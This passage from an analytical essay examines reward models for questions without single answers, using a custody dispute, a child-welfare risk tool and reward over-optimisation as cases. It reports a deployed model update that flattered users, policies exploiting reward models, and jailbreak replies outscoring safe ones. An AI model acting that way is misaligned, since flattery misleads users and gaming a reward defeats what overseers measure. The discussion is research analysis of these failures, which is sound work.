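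Real reward models can't assign arbitrary scores to options, and this restriction can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that when rewards are weighted sums of an option's features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank an option below one that every voter likes less.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF does respect majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. It also reports that, as the pool of raters grows, the data become almost certain to contain a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to shared care, shared care to B, and B to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities.

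### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, each reply gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely its scores vary. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then:

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a given value. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons.

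To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply. They tested it on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Calculated from each reply's mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It detected the mixture, falling to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without telling the model which was which.

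The r² measure is harder to use when the developer has no unmixed data for comparison. The other version of the model gave an r² of only 0.63 on the helpfulness data alone, so no fixed value of r² can show that the data contain conflicting standards. Careless ratings would also lower r².

A developer can also use the spread to avoid risky replies, by ranking them on the low end of their distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1 per cent of them. The fixed-scores version, ranking replies by the bottom 1 per cent of each distribution, did so on 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

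This kind of caution works better for handling jailbreaks than for advising parents. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would give a reply favoring parent A a 9 out of 10, the other 40 would give it a 3, and all 100 would give an evasive reply a 6. The reply favoring parent A has the higher average, 6.6, but the low end of its distribution is 3, so the evasive reply ranks higher. A developer who ranks replies this way has decided that upsetting some readers is worse than saying little.

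Votes also don't fully determine the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every μ and every σ by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. A 60 to 40 vote requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25, but the difference in means could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The developer could not learn from more comparisons of the same kind whether raters hold mild or strong views.

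Their solution is to ask two more questions about each reply on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. With the thresholds for these labels set at 0 and 1, the answers give two equations that can be solved for the reply's mean and standard deviation. If 84 per cent of raters find a reply acceptable and 50 per cent find it excellent, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 per cent find it acceptable and 50 per cent still find it excellent, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

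On four datasets with divided votes, this method beat the alternatives Fang and colleagues tested. But they generated the extra labels with other reward models and language-model judges, so the spread their model learned partly reflects those sources. Labels from people would be more useful for the parents' case. The acceptability question alone would distinguish the tolerant population from the divided one.

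A bell curve is also limited to one peak. If some raters give a reply 9 and others give it 3, the curve peaks between them, at a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with the technique behind many image generators. A language model reads the prompt and the reply. A small network then starts from random noise and, guided by that reading, removes the noise in ten steps until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form more than one peak.

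Wang and colleagues checked the peaks against repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's scores had several peaks for 37.6 per cent of replies where the human ratings differed by no more than one point, and for 55.5 per cent where they differed by at least two. Where the ratings included both low and high scores, the figure was 63.2 per cent. The peaks therefore reflect some human disagreement, but they would be a poor way to detect it. If a developer flagged every reply with several peaks, about 53 per cent of the flagged replies would have ratings at least two points apart, which is only slightly better than the roughly 43.5 per cent expected from flagging replies at random.

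The distribution is more useful for deciding when to trust the reward model than for ranking replies. On one helpfulness benchmark, setting aside the 30 per cent of comparisons the model was least certain about raised its accuracy from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent. When the model had to rank every reply, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

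If the data contain only winners and losers, Wang and colleagues have to invent target scores, +0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser. In the parents' case, 60 votes would pull reply A towards +0.5 and 40 would pull it towards −0.5. Two peaks could then appear even if most raters liked both replies.

### Representing several views

A distribution of scores shows that people differ, but not what they would say to the parents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three aims for a model answering people with different views. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people support, so it would explain the case for each home. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a stated perspective, so it might recommend parent A to a couple who say that closeness matters most to them. Under distributional pluralism, it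 gives each answer as often as people do, so it would recommend parent A in 60 per cent of conversations.

Only distributional pluralism needs the exact percentages, and it is the least suitable aim for advice to one family. It better suits predicting how a population would answer a questionnaire. The survey also warns that varied output proves little, because a model's answers may vary out of uncertainty and not reflect any human view. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests a training method, raises a similar concern that a model choosing its verdicts at random might do surprisingly well on the paper's tests. To check this, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 250 prompts and found that their model's verdicts on the same prompt were much more consistent than random ones.

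To present several views, a model must first learn what they are. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (November 2026) introduced a method for training a model that estimates which beliefs are present among raters, how common each one is, and how people who hold it would answer. The model learns this from the raters' choices, without data on who made them. For the parents, it might show that most people put the bond first and would choose parent A, while a large minority put stability first. This would be far more informative than a reward gap of 0.405, but it could be wrong. If the choices came from the tolerant population, the model might attribute them to two firm beliefs that few of the raters hold.

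Methods that account for diversity can still produce a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that alignment is no longer plural if it ultimately reduces several acceptable alternatives to one target. For example, a developer could learn a separate reward for each group of raters but then train the policy on the average of those rewards.

### Dropping disputed outputs

Another approach is to discard outputs the judges disagree about. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for doing this. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and two language models score each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. The method gives more weight to a judge that concentrates its probability on one score than to a judge that spreads it across several. It drops an answer if the judges' scores differ by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30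 per cent, or 1.2 points.

Dropping works through the training algorithm, which reinforces an answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The method gives a disputed answer the mean reward of the undisputed answers to the same prompt. If three undisputed answers have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a disputed fourth answer gets 0.6. Its advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

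On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339. Averaging two judges gave 0.307 for one pair, and dropping the answers they disagreed about raised this to 0.347. With a different pair, dropping such answers and also using confidence weighting gave 0.364. On a test of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant.

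The results were sensitive to the threshold, as this smaller test on 1,000 medical prompts shows.

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

The untrained model scored 0.266, so dropping 14 per cent of answers was worse than not training. It is hard to see why dropping 2 per cent hurt when dropping 5 per cent helped. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds only for the science test, so part of the medical pattern may be chance.

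In the parents' case, suppose one judge favours the bond and the other favours the stable home. They would disagree about every reply that recommends a parent, so the method would drop all of those replies, and training would compare only the ones that take no side. This avoids teaching the policy a false preference, but it doesn't correct a preference the policy already has. If the starting model recommended parent A in 80 per cent of its answers, nothing in the rewards would change that.

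If both judges favoured the stable home, the method would train the policy to recommend parent B as if the question had an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' shared biases remain. They also warn that the filter may remove an answer because one judge correctly noticed a danger that the other missed.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of language models with the full distribution of human labels, and notes that correlated errors limit what each extra model contributes. If n judges have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then by a standard formula their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two independent judges.

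### Rewarding abstention

A developer can also train a reward model to prefer a reply that declines to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues did this for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They used 100 expert-written questions, each with a passage that supports the answer. In half of the test conditions, they mixed that passage with nine irrelevant ones. In the other half, they removed it and related passages, and supplied ten irrelevant ones.

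Four language models answered every question under every condition, and another model labelled the answers. When the supporting passage was present, the researchers preferred attempted answers to abstentions, and ranked the attempts by faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness. When that passage was missing, they preferred any abstention to any attempt. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. They then trained models to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher score.

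Training on these pairs alone raised one model's accuracy only from 59.3 to 61.9 per cent. The gain was small because abstentions are usually short and the scoring method was sensitive to length, so a model could learn to favour replies of a certain length instead of learning when to abstain. After the researchers rewrote replies to make their lengths more similar and added pairs from a general dataset, accuracy reached 84.9 per cent. They tested only whether the models could pick the better of two replies, not whether a policy trained on these rewards would abstain at the right times.

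The method teaches a model to abstain when evidence is missing. This is useful in custody too, since a model should not recommend a home if it has no information about one of the parents. But the case of parents A and B is hard even when all the facts are available, and under this rule a model with perfect forecasts should always attempt an answer. The discarded ties would have been more relevant to this case, because they include pairs in which neither reply was labeled better.

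The reward is also hard to extend to indeterminate questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. For a question with a ground truth, the policy does best to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below t. The parents' question has no ground truth, so there is no such chance to compare with t. If the developer uses the 60 per cent vote instead, the policy will recommend parent A when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.7, so whether it makes a recommendation depends on the developer's choice of t.

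The label "abstention" is also too broad, because it covers two replies that a reward model should score differently. One says there isn't enough information, which would be false in this case. The other answers the question by saying that both homes would be good for the child and that the choice depends on what the parents value.

### Detecting indeterminate items

A developer who wants to treat indeterminate questions differently needs a way to identify them. The methods so far rely on the spread of scores, on disagreement between judges, or on a missing passage. A simpler idea is to ask a capable model which questions have a definite answer. Rhodes (2026) tested a closely related ability in *Not Self-Decidable* and found it unreliable.

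Rhodes took 832 conditions from six sources, including the European Union's AI Act, guidance for American financial firms, and the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit. Four models from three companies classified each condition as one a fixed procedure can settle or one that needs judgment. A program can check whether a firm sent a notice within three days, for example, but not whether a conflict of interest is "material".

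On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappa between 0.92 and 0.99. On regulatory text kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrongly classified 74 per cent of the checkable conditions in that text as needing judgment. But on the credit agent's rules it called 71 per cent of the judgment conditions checkable, and the other models also tended to make that mistake. A developer therefore can't assume that any one model will be the cautious choice. The percentages for the agent are rough, because only 24 of its conditions needed judgment. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added had the strongest tendency to call judgment conditions checkable.

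More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. On 71 conditions, the models disagreed before getting these instructions and all agreed afterwards, and their shared answer was right 57.7 per cent of the time. Labelling all 71 conditions checkable would have been right 74.6 per cent of the time.

Rhodes then tried writing a program to check each condition and counting the condition as checkable if the program agreed with a language-model judge. This also failed. Programs that agreed with the judge on some cases tended to agree with it on others, but agreement was barely related to whether the condition was truly checkable, because the judge missed the same things as the other models.

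Rhodes's recommended procedure uses the models' unanimous verdict only to decide which conditions to try first. It accepts a condition as checkable if the program reads records that the agent can't alter, and gives a different result when relevant facts change but the same result when someone rewords the record. On the agent's rules, the procedure accepted only about a quarter of the conditions and left the rest to a judge. Of those it accepted, 85 per cent were actually checkable, compared with 67 per cent of all the conditions.

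A question can require judgment and still have a single answer, as an easy custody case does even though no simple program can settle it. Even a perfect version of Rhodes's procedure would only separate checkable questions from the rest, leaving easy custody cases grouped with hard ones. Separating those is probably more difficult, because a developer can run a program to show that a condition is checkable but can't run anything to show that a question has no single answer.

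Mistakes in this sorting are also hard to notice. If a detector wrongly classifies the parents' question as having one answer, the reward model trains on the 60 to 40 vote as usual, and nobody looks at the item again. A developer should therefore collect response sets from people for a random sample of the items the detector passed, as well as for those it flagged. If most raters accept several replies to a passed item, the detector missed it. The sample can't settle whether a question is indeterminate, but it would show how often the detector misses disagreement or tolerance that people would report if asked.

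## Proxy substitution: when a measurable factor replaces the value

Courts and developers have to decide many questions that have no single answer. They often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a value they can't measure directly. Proxy substitution happens when, in practice, they pursue the proxy instead of the value.

### Substitution, estimation, bias and gaming

Suppose the judge in the case of parents A and B treats parent A's 42 hours of weekly care as evidence of a close bond, but gives them less weight after learning that parent A spent most of those hours on the phone. This is honest estimation, because the hours matter only as evidence of the bond. A judge who always underrates the care that fathers give is also trying to estimate the bond, but is biased because the errors run in one direction. A parent who takes over the school run just before the trial, purely to raise their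 hours, is gaming the measure.

Proxy substitution happens when the judge chooses parent A because 42 hours is more than 18, and would do so regardless of what could be inferred from the hours about the bond. It requires no bias or trick, and the judge may sincerely describe the decision as a finding about the child's interests.

We can test for substitution by finding cases where the proxy and the value would lead to different decisions, then checking which one the actual decision matches. This requires agreement that the two differ. Everyone can see that hours on the phone are a poor sign of closeness. But if a judge always prefers the parent with the larger house, a critic will call it substitution, and the judge may reply that space is part of what is good for a child. An indeterminate standard makes substitution tempting, because the judge needs some basis for a decision, but also hard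 to prove.

### What judges use instead

Mnookin expected judges without a usable standard to rely on intuition. A judge who has to give reasons can cite qualitative factors, such as the closeness of a bond or the stability of a parent. Scott and Emery call these factors proxies for best interests and argue that courts usually can't verify them, because a parent can't prove them to an outsider. One parent may know that the other takes little interest in the child, but unless the neglect is extreme, the judge will only hear two conflicting accounts. A judge or psychologist who meets the family during the divorce also sees the parents under unusual stress, and may mistake their reactions to it for bad character. A finding about "stability" may therefore depend mostly on how calmly each parent behaved during the case.

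Some laws give one factor enough weight to override the others. Advocates for mothers have won presumptions against parents who commit domestic violence, and fathers' groups have pressed courts and legislatures to penalise a parent who turns the child against the other parent. Scott and Emery accept that both factors reflect real concerns and could in theory make the law more determinate. But judges often can't tell a valid claim from a weak or false one. Since a successful claim can decide the case, parents have a reason to bring weak ones. Scott and Emery warn that this makes courts less likely to believe parents whose claims are true.

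### The expert's recommendation

Judges can also turn to a psychologist or other mental-health professional, who evaluates the family and often recommends an arrangement. Scott and Emery think this practice helps explain why the best-interests standard has lasted so long. Judges and legislators tolerate an indeterminate rule because they believe experts can apply it. Scott and Emery think this belief is mistaken, because clinical testimony in custody cases often fails to meet minimal standards of scientific validity and clinicians have no special skill at getting reliable information from divorcing parents. They conclude that the expert's participation "simply masks the failure" of the standard to guide anyone.

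The 2014 article relies partly on two reviews from 2005. Emery, Otto and O'Donohue found that the psychological tests designed for custody disputes were scientifically inadequate, and questioned whether even well-established tests of intelligence or personality were relevant to what courts need to know. Tippins and Wittmann found little or no empirical foundation for the conclusions that evaluators drew about custody. They distinguished between an evaluator's observations, inferences about the family, and recommendations about where the child should live, and urged evaluators to stop making such recommendations. The first review is not independent of the 2014 article, because Emery worked on both, but Tippins and Wittmann reached a similar conclusion separately.

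The law professor Nicholas Bala defended the recommendations in a reply the same year, arguing that evaluators can offer an opinion about a child's best interests even if they aren't "experts" in the strict sense. In its 2010 guidelines, the American Psychological Association acknowledged that the profession had not agreed on whether psychologists should make recommendations about the final custody decision.

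Bala's reply is a good defence of the evaluator's role as an investigator. An evaluator who has visited both homes and reports that the child sleeps badly in one gives the judge useful evidence, even without a validated test. But an evaluator who recommends parent A has also decided that closeness matters more than stability in this case, and a judge who adopts the recommendation may mistake that choice for a clinical finding.

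The professional form of a report may also affect its readers. NCCPR (2026), an American group that campaigns against needless removals of children, describes an experiment in which more than 400 Polish caseworkers read a summary of a family's case, written in the voice of either a professional filing a report or a family member. The facts were the same, but caseworkers who read the professional version reached more negative conclusions about the family. Judges might react differently from caseworkers.

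Scott and Emery recommend that courts screen psychological testimony in custody cases as they screen scientific evidence in other cases. This would remove the weakest testimony, but judges would still have to answer the original question, with less help.

### A risk score for child protection

Custody judges rarely write down which proxy they use, but the developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool had to choose one explicitly, and they published their reasons. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the tool since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, but staff can decide whether to investigate less serious reports, such as those about truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool searches the county's records on the people named in the report, including jail,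 probation and child welfare records, and produces a score from 1 to 20.

The score ranks children by the estimated probability that a court will order their removal from home within two years. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of papers published by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, explains why the developers predicted removal. They wanted to know each child's latent risk, the harm that would follow if nobody intervened, but learning this from data would have required records of children whom the authorities had left alone after a report. No such dataset exists, because the county had investigated about half of the children.

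The developers considered several other outcomes:

- Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are objective, but they were too rare. Over about five years, only 21 children suffered one more than 50 days after an earlier report.
- Official findings of maltreatment had no very meaningful definition for the less serious reports, which are the ones the tool is for.
- A new report about the same child was common enough to predict, and the first version of the tool used it alongside removal.

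*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the tool's second version stopped predicting new reports. A child could get a high score because of a custody dispute, where people call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted reports overrepresented Black children. The second version still predicted removal, as a sign that officials had been worried enough to take the child away.

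### How removal differs from welfare

Officials decide whether to remove a child, so a model that predicts removals learns about officials as well as families. If caseworkers and courts tend to remove children from parents with a certain disability, the model can learn to give those parents high scores, even if their children are as safe as others. The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, call it a valid concern that such models may predict the system's response rather than the true risk of harm.

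HRDAG (2023), a group of data analysts who audited the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected that some predictors cast permanent suspicion on parents. A parent can stop drinking or find a safer flat, but can't undo a past jail term.

Even a perfect forecast of removal would leave out much of a child's welfare, such as whether the child would be happier in foster care. Staff have to decide whether a visit is worthwhile, and the score doesn't measure whether it would help. One child may have a high risk that no investigator can reduce, while another has a moderate risk that one visit and some practical support would remove.

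The developers linked the score to hospital records to check it against data from outside the child welfare system. Compared with other children, those with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury, and 1.46 times the odds of one for an injury classed as abusive. The developers used cancer as a placebo because maltreatment doesn't cause it, so a good score should not predict it. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak and not statistically significant. The developers concluded that the tool identified only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

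The hospital data support the claim that the score is related to harm, but they don't show that it measures harm equally well for all children. Among children who weren't Black, high-risk reports were associated with 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, the placebo outcome. This result was statistically significant and slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. Cancer is rare in children, so the estimate is imprecise, but the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital use. Among Black children, the placebo test worked as expected, but the link with abusive injury was also weaker, at 1.23 times the odds.

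### What the evaluations measured

The county commissioned Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. Their report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a decision to investigate as accurate if officials then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both definitions depend on what other people did later. If investigators became more willing to open cases, measured accuracy would rise even if no child were safer.

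Their second evaluation followed children for six months. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), staff investigated more of the children with high scores and fewer of those with low scores. New reports and removals became less common. The gap between Black and White children narrowed by 32 per cent for investigations and 92 per cent for case openings, and closed for removals. However, the summary marks only the change in case openings as statistically significant. The later period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers tried to adjust for.

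These are useful findings about how the county treats families. But a fall in removals could mean that more children were safe at home or that officials missed more who weren't. A smaller racial gap is good evidence of more equal treatment, but it doesn't show whether the treatment was right.

A trial of a similar tool in Colorado comes much closer to measuring welfare. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which reports staff could see a score for, with 4,681 observations in total. That score also predicted removal within two years, but the researchers used hospital records to judge the results. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

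Investigations and services didn't increase for the children with the highest scores, so they don't explain this result. Notes from the team discussions suggest that having a summary of the family's history let staff focus on the current allegation and what had changed at home. The researchers also estimated that staff with the tool would do better than the tool alone. So a score that predicts removal can improve decisions about harm when people treat it as evidence and keep thinking about the child. The trial took place in a different county from Allegheny, but it belongs to a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers. Even so, its random design and outside measure of harm make it the strongest evidence for tools of this kind.

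### Who follows the score

The county's main answer to its critics is that staff use the Allegheny tool in the same way. Allegheny County DHS (2024) cites a study of a fault that made the tool display some wrong scores in its first year. Screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores, which they couldn't see, better than the wrong ones on their screens. This is good evidence against proxy substitution, because staff followed the facts when the displayed score was wrong. Supervisors also overrode about a quarter of the recommendations to investigate that the tool treated as mandatory. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which decisions based on the tool alone were racially biased and staff overrides reduced the bias.

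But the county has since made the score easier to follow. If it is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. In 2019 the second default applied only to scores below 11 in homes where every child was at least 12. Supervisors can override both defaults and often do, but some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to agree with the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The data don't determine that 18 is the right threshold, and *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit, examines how design choices like these can function as policy decisions.

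The county defends the tool partly by pointing out that, before it was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. In California, a similar model also did better than a standard checklist. Of the children it put in the top risk group, 74.9 per cent later went into foster care, against 50.3 per cent of an equally large group chosen with the checklist. But a model trained on the child welfare system's records has an advantage when researchers test it against later records from the same system, so the hospital results matter more.

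Proxy substitution can also happen in how people describe a score. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the developers' papers define the outcome as removal. A parent or new staff member who reads only the website will think that the tool measures the value itself.

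*AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the tool with Hello Baby, another risk model in the same county, which helps direct early support to families in need. It concludes that Hello Baby is better aligned with its goals. The purpose of a score affects how much its errors matter, because offering help to the wrong family does less damage than investigating the wrong family.

The county still described the tool as in use in late 2026. That March, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit by Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, to proceed against the county and six of its staff. WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, reports that the couple had taken their baby to a doctor because she wouldn't take her bottle. A medical professional reported them, and a foster family later got legal custody. The Hackneys allege that the county conspired to end their parental rights because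 of their disabilities, and the judge's decision means only that the case can continue. NCCPR repeats their lawyers' account that a caseworker told them "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." County policy is that no caseworker ever sees the score once an investigation has begun, so either the account is wrong or someone broke the policy. The family can't easily find out, because the county doesn't let families know their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center.

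### Why optimisation widens the gap

Any gap between the score and the value is more serious in reinforcement learning than in the Allegheny tool, because reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the policy to raise its score. The Allegheny tool predicts what will happen to families, and nobody trains the families to get better scores.

The first is selection. Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus a random error, and both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread. On average, half of any high score is then error, so a reply that scores 1 has an expected value of 0.5, and a reply that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. As the policy moves from the lower score to the higher one, the gap between score and expected value grows from 0.5 to 2. The value still rises in this example, but more slowly than the score.

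The value can fall when the proxy omits something that competes with what it includes. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, cite a theorem about this by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily costly behaviour. The theorem concerns a world in which:

- a person values several attributes and is always better off with more of each;
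- resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another;
- the AI system's reward depends on only some of the attributes;
- the system keeps increasing its reward for as long as it can.

The system eventually moves resources away from the attributes that the reward omits, until those attributes are as low as they can go. How much this harms the person depends on how badly they need those attributes.

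Suppose an AI model's reply to separating parents has 10 units of space to divide between reassurance (r) and frank warnings about the drawbacks of each home (h). Let the true value of the reply be ln r + ln h, so that both matter and a reply with almost none of either one is very bad. The reward model has learned only from ratings of how comforting replies are, so its score is r.

| Reassurance (the score) | Warnings | True value |
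|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

From 2 to 5, the score and the value rise together, so a developer who checked the replies would find them improving. After 5, every increase in the score makes the reply worse. The last steps barely change the score but cause most of the loss in value, and the value falls without limit as the warnings approach zero.

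The value can fall without limit because its formula uses a logarithm. If the value were √r + √h, it would fall only from 4.47 at the best point to 3.16 with no warnings. If it were r + h, dropping the warnings would not lower it. The theorem is therefore a reason to ask what a reward omits and how much people would mind losing it, but it doesn't prove that every incomplete reward leads to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better by updating the reward as the system changes the world. Stopping early also helps, and the penalty for drift in RLHF has a similar effect. However, a developer can't find the best stopping point from the score alone.

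### Over-optimisation in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The researchers could tell exactly when the policy went too far because they had decided in advance to treat the gold model as right.

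Developers of real systems have no gold model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in the company's tests, and early users seemed to like it.

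Giving judges a rubric doesn't remove the problem, because a rubric can omit attributes too. In the medical test by Liu and colleagues, the policy trained in one setting did worse than the untrained model. Over-optimisation could explain this result, but only if the judges' scores rose during training. Otherwise, the policy may have learned badly from noisy rewards.

### Best interests as a learned reward

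Benthall and Shekman propose that some AI systems should optimise a person's best interests directly. They model these systems on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who have a legal duty of loyalty and care towards another person, called the principal. The designer of a fiduciary AI would first establish the system's setting and principals, then assess the principals' best interests, combine them if there are several principals, and train the system to serve the result. To assess best interests, the designer could learn a reward from data about the principals.

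Benthall and Shekman discuss three kinds of data and the threats to the validity of each. The first is behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and people often act against their own interests, which may be why they wanted a fiduciary. The second is what people say they prefer. Their answers change with how the question is framed, can be inconsistent, and may be careless unless people have a reason to be accurate. The third is measured wellbeing, for example from surveys. This avoids some of the problems with choices, but it reflects a person's whole life and may be a poor measure of the part that the system affects.

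Many people would pay more to avoid a one-day delay now than to avoid the same delay a year from now, so no constant discount rate fits their choices. Benthall and Shekman mention the view that a fiduciary might have a duty to correct such inconsistencies and be more patient than the principal, but no measurement can determine how patient a person ought to be. Benthall and Shekman also advise against continuing to train the reward on data from the running system, because the system could then manipulate the people it learns from.

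They think the task is manageable because the designer only has to assess the principal's interests within a particular role. An investment adviser, for example, can ignore a client's friendships. This limit barely narrows the task in the case of the separating parents, because where a child lives affects almost every part of the child's life. It is also unclear whether the principal would be the parents, who use the system, or the child, whom the best-interests standard would put first.

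The law sometimes solves the problem by prescribing a proxy. Under the prudent investor rule, American trustees serve their beneficiaries by following accepted methods for balancing risk and return. If a beneficiary wants to sell shares in certain companies for political reasons, the trustee doesn't necessarily have to agree. The rule replaces a person's interests with a financial measure, but it does so openly, with legal authority and within a narrow field. This makes the replacement easier to accept than one that a judge or reward model makes unnoticed.

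Benthall and Shekman also imagine a "prudent user rule" for a social media company whose product turns out to be addictive and harmful. The company argues that it acted in good faith because engagement is a sign of what users want. Under the rule, a court could find the company negligent for using engagement as a proxy for users' best interests. The court would only need to know enough about addiction and wellbeing to see that the proxy was bad, without having to determine each user's best interests.

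### Over-optimisation without a true value

The theorem and the gold-model experiment both assume a true value that the policy can fall short of. If the parents' question has no single correct answer, there seems to be no such value, and over-optimisation may look meaningless.

The earlier test for indeterminacy gives it a meaning. Return to the reply with 10 units of space, but suppose that people weigh reassurance and warnings differently. Each defensible weight w for reassurance gives a different value:

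value = w ln r + (1 − w) ln h

This is highest when r = 10w. If the defensible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the best amount of reassurance is between 3 and 7, depending on the weight. Below 3, everyone agrees that the reply needs more reassurance. Between 3 and 7, people disagree about whether more would help, and no fact settles it. Above 7, more reassurance makes the reply worse by every defensible standard. A policy that has gone past 7 is over-optimised, even though nobody can say which reply is best.

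A developer could look for this region by asking raters whether replies are acceptable. Suppose 95 per cent of raters accept a typical reply early in training, but only 40 per cent do after the reward has risen further. The developer then has good reason to think the policy is exploiting the reward model, whatever the raters think about parents A and B. The reward model should not have been trained on these raters' ratings, and they should judge new replies from the current policy, because old replies don't show what it has since learned to do.

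But agreement among raters is only evidence that something is bad, and it can come too late, as it did with the GPT-4o update. People may enjoy each flattering reply and object only when they see what the flattery leads to, such as someone being encouraged to act on a bad idea. Raters can also miss a false statement that sounds right. Checks by people with more time or expertise, and records of what happened to users afterwards, would catch some of these failures. Hospital records served this purpose in the Colorado trial. Although people disagree about what makes a good childhood, hardly anyone thinks that more injuries are good for children.

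The test also misses changes within the disputed range. A policy could move from 3 units of reassurance to 7 without producing a reply that most raters reject. Similarly, a policy trained on the 60 to 40 vote with a weak penalty almost always recommends parent A. Nearly everyone in the tolerant population would accept each of those recommendations, but the policy almost never gives the other acceptable answer. The developer has to compare replies across many families to notice this, because no single reply is bad.

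## Time counts: when a proxy cannot be avoided

Proxies can distort decisions, but a court may be unable to avoid them in a dispute between two fit parents, because the judge has to decide without being able to observe what is best for the child. Of the proxies it could use, the simplest is a time count, in hours, days or overnights.

### Why some proxy will decide

The argument that courts can't avoid proxies has three premises:

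1. The court must decide. If it refuses, the child stays where the child already lives, and that is also a result.
2. Nobody can verify which home is better for the child, in the sense of proving it to an outsider such as a judge.
3. A court can act only on what it observes or what someone proves to it.

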